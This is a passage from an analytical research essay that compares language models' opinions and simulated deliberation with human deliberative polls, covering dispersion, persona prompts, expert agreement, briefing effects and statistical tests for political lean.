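Flechtner also tested 1,980 groups of five model agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The groups used 11 configurations of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Two configurations mixed agents from different developers. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

In 1,320 of the groups, each agent answered the DRI questionnaire, spoke in two rounds of discussion, and answered again. Some of these groups received only a basic instruction to deliberate, while others received detailed instructions to give reasons, engage with other agents' arguments and avoid premature consensus. In the remaining 660 groups, the agents answered twice with no discussion in between.

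The models' discussions scored an average of 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of discussion quality, close to the 2.98 for human speech at Europolis, a deliberative poll held across the European Union.

The models' gain in DRI was much smaller than that of the human assemblies. With detailed instructions, the models' DRI rose by 0.029 more than in the groups that had no discussion, compared with a rise of 0.099 in the 12 human assemblies. With the basic instruction, the gain was not reliably different from zero. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, an abstract about the same runs, reports p = 0.005 for the effect of the detailed instructions but adds that the effect was not significant after correction at the level of topics. When Flechtner resampled the topics, the 95% interval was −0.004 to 0.076 for the models and 0.026 to 0.196 for the humans. The models may not have improved at all, and the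 size of the human gain is uncertain too, so "about a third of the human gain" is only a rough description.

Results also varied by topic. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative for Swiss health-care reform and for begging in Uppsala. Flechtner thinks models do better on practical local questions than on contested moral ones. This is plausible, but 12 topics are too few to be confident.

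The gain may also be small because the agents started with very similar answers. Such agents may already have a high DRI, as a group of clones would, leaving little room for improvement.

#### Much closer together than people

The agents started with very similar answers. Flechtner measured dispersion by treating each participant's answers as a point in space, with one dimension per question, and calculating the average distance between points.

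| | Before deliberation | After deliberation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Agents with detailed instructions | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |
| Agents with the basic instruction | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |

The agents' dispersion of 6.51 is closer to the human figure after deliberation than to the one before it. This means very little, because the same is true of any group with a dispersion below about 18.2, including a group of clones, whose dispersion is 0. Applying the formula for λ to dispersion alone gives about 10, so people would have had to converge ten times as much as they did to become as uniform as the agents.

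Low dispersion among models doesn't show that their judgement is informed, because copies of a model that had learned only what people think before deliberating would agree just as closely. Mixing models from different developers raised the starting dispersion to about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

Flechtner emphasises that people converged while the agents moved apart. This difference may not reveal much about how models deliberate, because agents that begin so close together have little room to converge, and almost any change in their answers will separate them. Some of the human convergence might also have happened without deliberation, as it did in the control groups that Goyal and colleagues studied.

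In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged one another's way of framing the issue. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different aspects of a position they shared. Flechtner suggests that models may begin with the shared understanding that a human group has to build. If so, the models have a meta-consensus, but the average score of 0.18 that Kreia Umbelino and Veri found suggests that it often differs from the one human panels reach.

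### Can personas supply the missing variety?

In a pilot of 60 deliberations with two models and three topics, Flechtner tested whether the agents were alike only because they all received the same prompt. For each topic, he sorted the real participants into five clusters by their pre-deliberation considerations, had a model write a profile of each cluster's outlook, and gave one profile to each agent in a group.

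Dispersion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the 18.8 in human assemblies. This overshoot is unsurprising because each cluster got one agent, whatever its size, and the profiles concentrated on the considerations that set each cluster apart. On Australia's energy future, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so a single unusual participant had as much weight as a group of 14.

The DRI still didn't rise, and with this much disagreement at the start, a lack of room for improvement is a less likely explanation. The estimated effect of the personas on the gain in DRI was −0.058, which could easily be due to chance.

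The agents came to agree more about considerations, by 0.066, but not about policies (−0.008). On the same topics, the human participants came to agree more about both, by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies. Flechtner reads this as a sign that models adjust their considerations to fit their policy rankings, whereas people do the reverse. But if the agents had done that, their considerations and policy rankings should have matched better afterwards, and the DRI should have gone up. A simpler reading is that the agents picked up some of each other's concerns but kept their own policy rankings.

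The agents had a reason to keep their positions, since the prompt told each one to adopt its viewpoint consistently in both the surveys and the discussion. That instruction doesn't explain why their considerations changed, because the profiles described those considerations. A fairer test would give agents a starting view and leave them free to abandon it.

#### Too little variety within groups

Personas based on demographic details have a different problem. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had models stand in for 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. They used choices between policy proposals to place the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar preferences are close together.

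The simulated people's positions on the map varied much less than those of real people. Their variance was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil and 8.6% to 10.5% in France, and it stayed below the human variance in all 270 repeat fits of the map. The Chilean results covered nine models at three levels of randomness, so raising the randomness did not close the gap.

These percentages look far worse than Flechtner's partly because variance uses squared distances. The agents in his main experiment were about a third as far apart as people, which corresponds to roughly 12% of the human variance.

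The models preserved some political variety. One model, Qwen3-32B, kept 59% of the distance between left-wing and right-wing Chileans but only 6% of the overall variance. The prompt stated each person's position on a left-right scale, and when the researchers removed it, the left-right division became almost impossible to recover from the model's choices. The models could turn a label into a typical left-wing or right-wing answer, but they could not reproduce the many other differences among people with the same label.

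This also did not make the models good at predicting individuals. On a held-out set of the Chilean choices, they matched the real person's choice 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predicting the more popular proposal for everyone was right 68% of the time.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared AI-generated respondents with its own kind of survey. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. This fits with Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's results, and with the Korean personas that gave the same answers far more often than real people with matching demographics. A model that answers according to a stereotype will exaggerate the differences between groups and understate those within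 them.

Participants in Dallas met Republicans who disagreed with other Republicans, and some of what they learned may have come from that. A simulated deliberative poll that repeats one typical Democrat and one typical Republican several times has the partisan gap but lacks disagreement within each party, so it can't show how encountering that disagreement affects opinion.

### Does one assistant need a population's variety?

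Most people who consult a chatbot want help from one assistant, and nobody expects one person to hold the full range of a country's opinions. A citizen who has deliberated for a weekend also leaves with one set of opinions. On this view, it is a mistake to mark a model down because a thousand copies of it agree, since polling the copies is like surveying one juror a thousand times.

This seems right for default answers, and it means that much of the comparison doesn't apply. Dispersion and convergence, like softening and the partisan gap, describe groups, so their absence from a single model's default answers isn't evidence that its judgement is uninformed. Two questions still apply to a single model. One is whether its position is closer to the public's average before or after deliberation, which λ measures. The other is whether it links considerations to policies as deliberators do, which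 the individual DRI can measure.

The reply doesn't work when models take the place of a group. A simulated panel needs variety among its members, because otherwise it has no disagreements to work through. Some theorists would still accept a panel that didn't match the population person for person. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* discusses "discursive representation", which means representing a society's arguments, values and ways of reasoning instead of its individual members. A panel could then have one agent for each important point of view, however many people hold it, much as Flechtner's pilot did. But the agents would have to argue for those views as the people who hold them do, and respond to the other agents. The pilot gives little reason to think that a persona prompt is enough to make them do this.

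Even a single assistant may need this kind of variety within its answers. Someone who asks about the Bloomfield Track could reasonably expect to hear about both the reef and the need for access, whatever the model would choose. The DRI questionnaires could help researchers test whether a model covers both sides. They could ask it what matters in deciding the issue, without showing it the statements, and count how many of the considerations that deliberators on each side rated highly appear in its answer.

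## Whether models respond to facts as informed citizens do

People learn facts in deliberative polls, and in some polls the best-informed participants changed their opinions most. There is little evidence yet on whether models' default answers respond to facts similarly. The closest studies examine whether models agree with experts and how simulated partisans react to a briefing.

"Fact-sensitive" can mean at least three things:

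- Someone knows the relevant facts.
- Their positions fit what experts on the subject agree about.
- They change position when they get relevant information that they didn't have before.

Knowing the facts, agreeing with informed people and changing one's mind after a briefing do not always go together. A criminologist may know the statistics on prisons and still favour longer sentences because she thinks murderers deserve them. A man may agree with dentists about fluoride in tap water only because his party supports it, without knowing any dentistry. Someone who already knows everything in a briefing booklet has no reason to change his mind after reading it. This last case is especially relevant to models, since their training text probably covers much of what a booklet contains.

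### What participants learn

In Dallas, participants' scores on factual questions rose by 14 percentage points. The first deliberative poll gives a better idea of what people learn, because its organisers published the results for each question. In April 1994, 301 British people met in Manchester for a weekend to discuss crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* how many of them correctly answered four true-or-false questions about the legal system.

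| Statement | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe | True | 50% | 80% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined | True | 20% | 58% |
| A local magistrate's court can hold a jury trial | False | 58% | 68% |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death | False | 85% | 80% |

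The average score rose from 53% to 71%. Scores on general questions about British politics didn't improve, so participants seem to have learned mainly about the subject of the weekend.

The two facts that spread most both suggest that Britain was already punishing people heavily, and participants became less keen on punishment. Their average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.7 to 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Luskin and colleagues think that these facts, along with arguments about the cost and ineffectiveness of prison, made some participants hesitate. If they are right, organisers can influence a poll's outcome by choosing which facts to include, even if every fact is true.

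Current models would probably do well on the knowledge questions from deliberative polls, though nobody appears to have tested them on questions from a range of these polls. Such a test would have to account for dates, because the right answer about life sentences depends on which countries belonged to the European Community in 1994. A high score would show that a model has the facts that deliberators learn, but not that those facts affect its opinions.

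### Whether the people who learn most change most

Luskin and colleagues also tested whether better-informed participants in Manchester changed their opinions more. They combined the policy questions into five indices, such as support for tougher punishment, and compared each person's change with how many of seven factual questions they answered correctly at the end. On four of the five indices, better-informed people moved further in the direction the whole group moved. Someone with all seven right moved about 7% to 10% of the scale further than someone with none right, while the average participant moved only 3% to 6% of the scale on those indices. On the fifth index, about social causes of crime such as poor discipline in schools, knowledge made no difference.

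This analysis measures learning by what people knew at the end of the weekend, not by how much their knowledge increased. Someone who knew all seven answers before arriving therefore counts as one of the people who learned most. Luskin and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a perfect score can't improve, and that people who already know a lot about a subject usually learn more about it. That may be true, but the result would look the same if attentive people both knew more and responded more to everything that happened in Manchester.

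Other polls give mixed results. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes an Australian poll on whether to become a republic, in which gains in knowledge were found to drive the change in opinion. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, examined Europolis, which brought 348 Europeans to Brussels in 2009. Their support for immigration rose from 5.5 to 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, while a control group's stayed at 5.1. Sanders tested five explanations for changes like this, including gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion and pressure to conform, and found none of them satisfactory.

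One possible reason is that facts can push people in opposite directions. Sanders describes an older theory that knowledge strengthens the opinions people already have. If so, supporters and opponents of immigration could both learn a lot and move further apart, and these shifts would cancel out in the average.

So we can't assume that deliberators' opinions change mainly because they learn facts. A model could know everything deliberators know and still not share their opinions, which weakens the simplest version of the informed-deliberator hypothesis.

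### Agreement with experts

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared models' default answers with expert opinion. They chose five topics on which they judged that experts largely agree: limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified (GM) food, keeping tariffs low, adding fluoride to water and requiring vaccination for school. They worded each topic in two opposite ways, so a model that always said yes would get half the answers wrong. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether each policy would benefit society, and had them give a reason before voting yes or no.

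The models gave the expert answer 39 times out of 40. According to the paper's text, every model matched the experts, but its table of votes shows one exception. Claude Sonnet voted against banning GM foods and also against allowing them "because they are safe to consume". It may have objected to the wording of the second statement, but the two votes leave its position unclear.

The same models also voted on ten contested topics, again with two wordings each. By my count, 71 of the 80 votes were on the side Americans would usually call liberal. All four models favoured universal healthcare and more immigration, and voted against the statement that people should be free to eat as much meat as they want without government pressure.

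That lean makes the near-perfect match with experts harder to interpret, because a model that always gave the Democratic answer would also have matched the experts on most of these topics. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support limits on carbon emissions and vaccination requirements. The same was true of free trade in Dallas, where Democrats favored the Trans-Pacific Partnership much more than Republicans did even before deliberating. A better test would include several topics on which experts disagree with the left.

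Facts alone also don't determine which policy is right. Experts can establish that vaccines are safe, but whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children depends partly on how much weight to give parents' choices. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus can change and can be wrong.

#### Voting for someone else

In the paper's main experiment, the models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans. In one version, the model predicted how each person would vote. In the other, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for that person in the short and long term, and the researchers calculated the vote from those scores.

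When the calculation emphasised the long term, votes on the consensus topics generally moved towards the experts' views. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested topics, votes moved towards the model's default. For GPT-4o, agreement with its default rose from 63% to 83%. The change was largest for invented Republicans, whose agreement with the models' defaults on contested topics rose from 19% to 62%.

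Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more biased ones, but the two could be a single effect. The models' defaults matched the experts almost everywhere, so on the consensus topics a move towards the default is also a move towards the experts. The experiment therefore can't distinguish models using evidence from models applying their own opinions to someone else's situation. GPT-4o mini also didn't move consistently towards the experts. When its votes came from the long-term scores, only 3% opposed higher tariffs, yet 100% favoured keeping tariffs low.

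#### More recent models

Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. The closest update is Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums, in which eight leading models' answers matched the Swiss government's recommendation on 48% to 89% of the votes. A government's recommendation isn't an expert consensus, and agreement with it is again hard to interpret. DeepSeek V3.2's answers matched the government's position 89% of the time and that of the centrist party Die Mitte 88% of the time, so the result could reflect the model's political leanings as easily as a tendency to follow official advice.

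### How simulated partisans react to a briefing

Wali and Tayyab tested whether models change their answers as people do when given new information. They built 526 personas from the records of the Dallas participants, each with 13 details such as party, age, education and state. GPT-5.1 answered 72 of the poll's questions as each persona, then answered them again with a balanced briefing placed before the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as each of the 526 personas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 questions as 100 personas. The models never saw their earlier answers and had to reply with a single number. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

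The main result comes from five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Four are hostile, such as "They are not thinking clearly." The other, more generous statement says they have good reasons but there are better ones on the other side. Participants rated each statement from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree).

Wali and Tayyab averaged the changes on all five statements without reversing the scale for the generous one, so more agreement with that statement counted as more hostility. They report results for each statement only for people, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so the table gives corrected figures for those three.

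| | Change as published | Corrected change | Hostility before | Hostility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Dallas | −0.21 | −0.62 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | – | – | – |

People became less hostile to the other party, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. Gemini, Claude and Llama moved in the same direction as people but further, and DeepSeek hardly moved. Wali and Tayyab say the models that moved too far changed five to seven times as much as people. The correction reduces Gemini's figure from about six and a half times the human change to about twice.

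They call the underlying problem self-sycophancy. They think the model goes along with its own stereotype of a Democrat or a Republican instead of reasoning from the briefing, but acknowledge that answers alone can't show whether this happens inside the model.

#### Moving the right way and ending up further off

The published figures show how much each group changed but not where it started. GPT-5.1's personas began less hostile than people were even after deliberating, so becoming more hostile brought them closer to the deliberators' average of 5.8. Gemini's personas began near the people who hadn't deliberated, then moved toward the deliberators' average and past it.

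The result is the same if we compare the five statements one by one and combine the differences into a single distance, as in the earlier calculations. GPT-5.1's distance from the deliberators' answers fell from 3.6 to 3.1, while Gemini's rose from 2.9 to 4.3.

Wali and Tayyab had good reason to measure change, since they wanted to know whether simulated citizens could predict the effect of a deliberative poll, and GPT-5.1 would have predicted the wrong effect. But the direction of change can be misleading about whose opinions a model's answers resemble, and GPT-5.1 wasn't a good match before or after the briefing. After it, the model's personas gave an average of 4.9 to the statement that the other side believes things that aren't true, compared with 7.4 for people who had deliberated.

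#### Who "those people" are

The standard prompt didn't say which people the statements were about. This is a particular problem for the 200 independents, who have no obvious opposing party. Of all the groups GPT-5.1 played, independents had the largest increase in hostility (+0.69).

In a separate test, Wali and Tayyab left out the independents and named the party, as in "Democrats just don't know enough" for a Republican persona. GPT-5.1's personas still became more hostile, but by only 0.24 points. For Gemini, the change among Democrats and Republicans shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34, which is close to the published human figure. Much of Gemini's overshoot therefore seems to depend on an ambiguous phrase.

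The researchers also asked personas about their own party. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became 1.09 points less critical of it, and Gemini's became 0.42 points more critical. Wali and Tayyab take these opposite patterns as their strongest evidence for stereotypes. But they don't report how people responded to the same statements about their own party, so we can't tell which model is less realistic.

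#### Articles about pasta and chess

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. These articles contain no information about either party, so an informed citizen's answers shouldn't change much. But the average answer fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility, because the increase disappears without that content. That seems right, but an article about pasta also changed the personas' answers more than a weekend of deliberation changed people's, by either of the two human figures. Adding almost any text to the prompt may change the answers, so a difference before and after a briefing doesn't show that the model responded to the information in it.

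The irrelevant articles can play the same role as the control group in a deliberative poll. Subtracting their effect from the published changes leaves +1.25 for GPT-5.1 and −0.61 for Gemini. After this adjustment, GPT-5.1's reaction to the political content is even less like people's than it first appeared, and Gemini's is more like theirs. The adjustment is rough because we don't know how the irrelevant articles affected the answers to each statement. They also moved two different models by exactly the same amount, which is a little odd, so the test would be worth repeating with other articles.

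#### Policy and factual questions

The models did better on policy. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 policy questions (26%), compared with four of the five statements about the other party. But five statements is a small sample, and on one of those four, people's average moved by only 0.01. The difference between policy questions and party statements isn't statistically significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests.

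Individual personas also changed their minds about policy less than people did. About a third of people's answers were the same both times, compared with half to three-quarters of the models'. 8% of GPT-5.1's answers moved by two points or more, compared with 48% of people's, though some of the change in people's answers will be noise.

Nine of the 72 questions were about facts, but Wali and Tayyab don't report separate results for them. Those results would have shown whether the briefing changed the personas' factual beliefs, which would be a more direct test of sensitivity to facts than their opinion of the other party.

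### People got more than a briefing

The people in this comparison spent a long weekend talking to one another and questioning experts, while the models read a text. This is the most obvious objection to the comparison, and Wali and Tayyab list it among their limitations. It is especially serious for the statements about the other party, because people in Dallas met its supporters.

The objection probably matters more for some issues than for others. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe an experiment inside a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. Half of the participants first discussed the local airport, and the other half first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone answered the questionnaire again before switching topics. Both halves had received the same briefing materials,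 so any difference between their answers came from the formal discussions.

Those discussions accounted for much of the change on one issue but not on the other. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion matters more when an issue is less prominent, perhaps because people have thought about it less. On some issues, then, reading and informal conversation beforehand may cause much of the change, and comparing participants with a model that reads a briefing would be fairer there.

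Wali and Tayyab also added discussion by showing each persona comments from other simulated participants. GPT-5.1's increase in hostility fell from 0.50 to 0.17, but Gemini overshot by even more than before. Letting Gemini reason before it answered didn't remove the overshoot either. The agents' mixed reactions resemble those in the Shin-Kori simulation, where reading two short summaries moved most models in the opposite direction from the Korean panel.

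### Default answers with more information

Wali and Tayyab's models answered as personas rather than by default, so the results don't show how a model's own position would change. Some of the questions hardly make sense without a persona, because a model answering as itself has no opposing party.

Barmettler's referendum study is more useful here because the models voted without a persona. They read a brief official summary, the summary with factual background, or the full booklet with arguments for and against. Depending on the model, 81% to 96% of votes were the same across all three versions. Grok changed most clearly, with its share of yes votes rising from 6% with the summary to 25% with the full booklet, though only seven votes changed.

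People, like these models, don't often switch sides completely, so the rarity of switches doesn't show that information has no effect on the models. In Manchester, between 2% and 29% of participants switched sides, depending on the question. The models' training data may also have already included the arguments, since the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026.

To find out whether default answers respond to facts, researchers would need to use facts that the model can't already know. They could invent a town that is deciding whether to build a bridge, and vary one relevant detail, such as the cost or the number of people who would use it. They should also vary an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the railings, to measure how much the answers change for no good reason. If a group of citizens answered the same questions after discussing the same details, researchers could see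 whether the same facts changed the model's answers and the citizens' answers, and by how much.

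## How to rule out political lean, education and memory

If a model's position coefficient, λ, is well above 1/2, its default answers are closer to the public's answers after deliberation than to the public's answers before it. This could happen for reasons that have little to do with informed judgement. The model might lean politically in the direction the deliberators happened to move, it might share the opinions of educated people, or its training text might have included the poll's results.

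### How a lean can imitate deliberation

Imagine a model that sits 2 points to the left of the pre-deliberation average on all ten questions of a poll. After deliberation, each average moves by half a point. If nine move left and one moves right, then

λ = (9 × 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 × 0.5) / (10 × 0.5²) = 8/2.5 = 3.2

If five move left and five move right, the products cancel and λ is 0. The model's answers relative to the original public are the same in both cases, so the difference in λ comes entirely from which way the deliberators moved.

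The remedy is to calculate λ separately for the questions on which the deliberators moved left and those on which they moved right. For this model, λ is 4 on the first set and −4 on the second, however many questions each set contains. A model that resembled the deliberators would have a λ close to 1 on both.

A model could also resemble the deliberators and have a lean on top. If its answers were always 2 points to the left of the *post*-deliberation averages, its two coefficients would be 5 and −3, which looks a lot like pure lean. Fitting a straight line separates the two:

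model's distance to the left of the old average = L + t × (deliberators' shift to the left)

Rightward shifts count as negative. L is the lean, and t is how closely the model follows the deliberators after allowing for the lean. Both models have L = 2, but t is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

A model's lean is unlikely to be the same size on every question. It may be far to the left on gun control but have no clear lean on drug patents. Multiplying L by each question's pre-deliberation partisan gap would be better, because the expected lean would then be largest where the parties disagree most. As with λ, using a different half of the sample for each side of the equation keeps the two sides' errors independent.

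### Which way deliberators move

A model's political lean matters here mainly if deliberation moves people in one political direction more often than the other. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, give some reason to think it does. They examined 65 statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark on which average opinion had changed significantly. People tended to move towards cosmopolitan (seeing issues across national borders), egalitarian and collectivist values. A left-leaning model would probably share many of these values, so across a whole series of polls its answers could resemble those people give after deliberating.

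Gastil and colleagues had no data on statements where opinion didn't change, so they couldn't tell how often deliberation moves people in these directions. That gap matters less here, because questions with tiny shifts have almost no effect on λ. The pattern was also strongest for statements about facts. If people move left on some question because they learned something true, a model that agrees with them isn't necessarily biased. The direction test can show that a model follows deliberators in both directions, but it can't show that agreement in one direction is unfounded.

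The 2019 America in One Room poll has many more proposals to run the test on besides refugees and the minimum wage. Participedia's entry, *America in One Room*, gives these averages on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 5.4 | 3.7 | Left |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 3.9 | 2.5 | Left |
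| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 6.9 | 7.9 | Left |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 4.3 | 3.5 | Left |
| Give every child a government-funded bond | 5.1 | 2.5 | Right |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous version of Medicare | 5.7 | 4.9 | Right |
| Cover public college tuition for those who can't afford it | 5.4 | 4.7 | Right |
| Impose a wealth tax on the richest | 6.2 | 5.8 | Right |

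We can define a leftward shift as one towards the side that Democrats favoured more than Republicans did before deliberating, so that we don't rely on intuition about what counts as left. Fishkin and colleagues give party averages for the 26 extremely polarised proposals, and Participedia gives whole-sample averages for 18 of these. The sample moved left on 11 of the 18 and right on seven.

A model 2 points to the left of the original public on all 18 proposals would have a λ of 0.34. Its λ would pass 1/2 only with a lean of about 2.9 points, so on this poll a moderate lean alone wouldn't make a model's opinions look deliberated. Splitting the proposals by the direction of the public's shift reveals the lean, with a λ of 1.56 where the public moved left and −1.30 where it moved right.

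The choice of topics can remove this protection. The same model has a λ of 1.37 on the four immigration proposals among the 18, where opinion always moved left, and a λ of −0.65 on the five economic ones. A researcher who tested only immigration could easily mistake this model for an informed deliberator, and one who tested only economics would conclude that it was further from the deliberators than the public was before deliberation.

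In the Dallas data, the child bonds proposal accounts for nearly two-thirds of the squared shifts to the right, so the rightward λ depends heavily on it. "Left" means only the Democratic side in 2019, so support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership counts as left, though many people on the left have opposed trade agreements. Leaving out the Trans-Pacific Partnership question lowers the overall λ from 0.34 to 0.24.

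### How stable models' lean is

The lean is well documented, though its size depends on the questions, as the Swiss referendums showed. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) reports a left lean in models' assumptions about economic policy. In the Brookings tests, Grok had moved right on one political quiz since earlier testing, but the other quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". It therefore seems unwise to subtract a lean measured by a political quiz from a model's answers to a deliberative poll. Fitting the line above instead estimates the lean from the poll's own questions.

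A lean can also come from what a model reads while answering. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested this during Japan's general election in February 2026. They described invented voters to five models with web search and asked which of 11 parties each voter should support. The voters varied in sex, region and whether they lived in a city, and most stated a view on one of 12 issues. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X.

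When the voter stated no view, three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time, and the other two refused to choose in more than half of cases, so the models did not uniformly lean left. But when the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. On every issue where the Communists took a left-wing position, at least one other party shared it.

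Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on an open website, while the major Japanese news organisations try to block AI companies' software from reading their sites. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) goes further and describes the results as driven by the sources models can access.

The paper's supplementary tests suggest that explanation is incomplete. After the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with and without web search. The preference for the Communists became much weaker without search in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, as the explanation predicts, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. Search also made little difference in two larger models. A left-wing view raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 56 points with search and 60 without in GPT-5.4, and by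 43 points with search and 42 without in Claude Opus 4.6. In the main experiment, the Grok models had the largest effects, and they cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source.

The party's open website might still matter if the models had read it in training. But Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and still scored as liberal on both quizzes. The articles it cited often had little to do with the question, so they may have had little influence on the answer.

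The Japanese experiment is about advice to voters with stated views, so it provides little evidence about models' default opinions. It is still a reason to turn web search off when comparing models with deliberators, or at least to report results with search on and off. Otherwise, a model's apparent position may depend on which websites it found that day.

### Resembling educated people

Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that some OpenAI models trained on human feedback had opinions closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. Those models are long obsolete, and current ones may differ. But if current models still share the opinions of educated people, and deliberation moves the public toward those opinions, a model could match the public's views after deliberation for that reason alone.

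A related, older problem in political science is how to estimate what the public would think if it knew more. Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus, Martin Gilens and others have tried to do this using only ordinary surveys. They take a survey that includes factual questions and fit a regression that predicts each person's opinion from their knowledge and characteristics such as education, income and age. The regression lets the effect of knowledge vary with those characteristics. They then predict everyone's opinion again with the same characteristics but the highest knowledge score, and average the predictions to estimate informed opinion.

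Here is an invented example in which half the public are graduates and the proposal is a carbon tax.

| | Share who are informed | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80% | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| Non-graduates | 20% | 30% | 50% | 34% |

Support among the whole public is 50%. If everyone were informed, support would be 70% among graduates and 50% among non-graduates, so the estimate of informed opinion is 60%. We can't get this number by asking only the people who are already informed, because four-fifths of them are graduates.

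Now suppose that deliberation makes everyone informed, and that a model supports the tax 66% of the time. The model is 16 points from the public before deliberation and 6 points from the public after it, with a λ of 1.6. But it exactly matches graduates who haven't deliberated.

The basic test is therefore whether the post-deliberation answers are closer to the model's than educated participants' *pre*-deliberation answers are. In the example they aren't. Because there are fewer graduates, their average is noisier and will look further from the model's answers. If 175 of the 523 people in Dallas had degrees and ratings had a standard deviation of 3, sampling error would add about 0.05 per question to the squared distance between the model and the graduates, and about 0.02 to the squared distance between the model and everyone. Researchers can subtract these amounts before comparing.

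A stricter version calculates λ using only graduates' answers before and after deliberation. In the example, graduates move from 66% to 70% and the model is at 66%, so its λ is 0. A model with a λ near 1 in this version would resemble graduates who had deliberated, which education alone couldn't explain.

#### Whether deliberators move towards the educated

If deliberation usually moved people towards educated opinion, it would be hard to tell whether a model's opinions resembled those of people who had deliberated or those of educated people. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined this movement in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue. It counted men, and people with above-median education or income, as socially advantaged. Groups did not routinely move towards the views of their advantaged members, and had a slight tendency to move away from them.

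So a model with the opinions of educated people shouldn't automatically end up close to deliberators. There should also be many questions on which the public moved away from educated opinion, and if a model still matched the deliberators on those, education would be unlikely to explain it. These expectations rest on an average over many groups and issues, so a particular poll could differ. Participedia reports that differences of opinion by education broadly shrank in Dallas, but that could happen because non-graduates moved, graduates moved, or both did. The published tables split participants by party, so the education test requires the individual answers.

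Education and political lean also overlap, since American graduates now tend to be more Democratic than other voters, so a model could fail both tests for the same reason. Researchers can add the difference between graduates and the whole public to the line's equation, alongside the partisan gap, and check whether t is still clearly above 0.

#### Regression estimates as another reference

In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) compared regression estimates of informed opinion with the results of deliberative polling on the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but many of these effects cancelled out across people, so the public's average usually changed only modestly. On a significant minority of issues, it changed substantially.

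Sturgis takes the similarity as some support for both methods. That seems fair, although two methods that usually predict little change will often agree anyway. Agreement on the minority of issues with large shifts would be more convincing evidence.

People who know more about politics also differ in ways that the survey doesn't measure, such as how much they care about it, and the regression method is known to attribute some of the effects of those differences to knowledge. General political knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gilens found that knowing specific facts about a policy can affect opinions beyond the effect of general knowledge, and participants in Manchester mostly learned specific facts.

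These estimates would still be a useful second reference for models. They need only an ordinary survey with some knowledge questions, so they could cover many more issues than deliberative polls do. If a model resembles deliberators because it is informed, its answers should also be close to the estimates. If it matches the deliberators but not the estimates, the cause may be discussion, something peculiar to the poll, or the model's memory of the results.

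### Remembering the results

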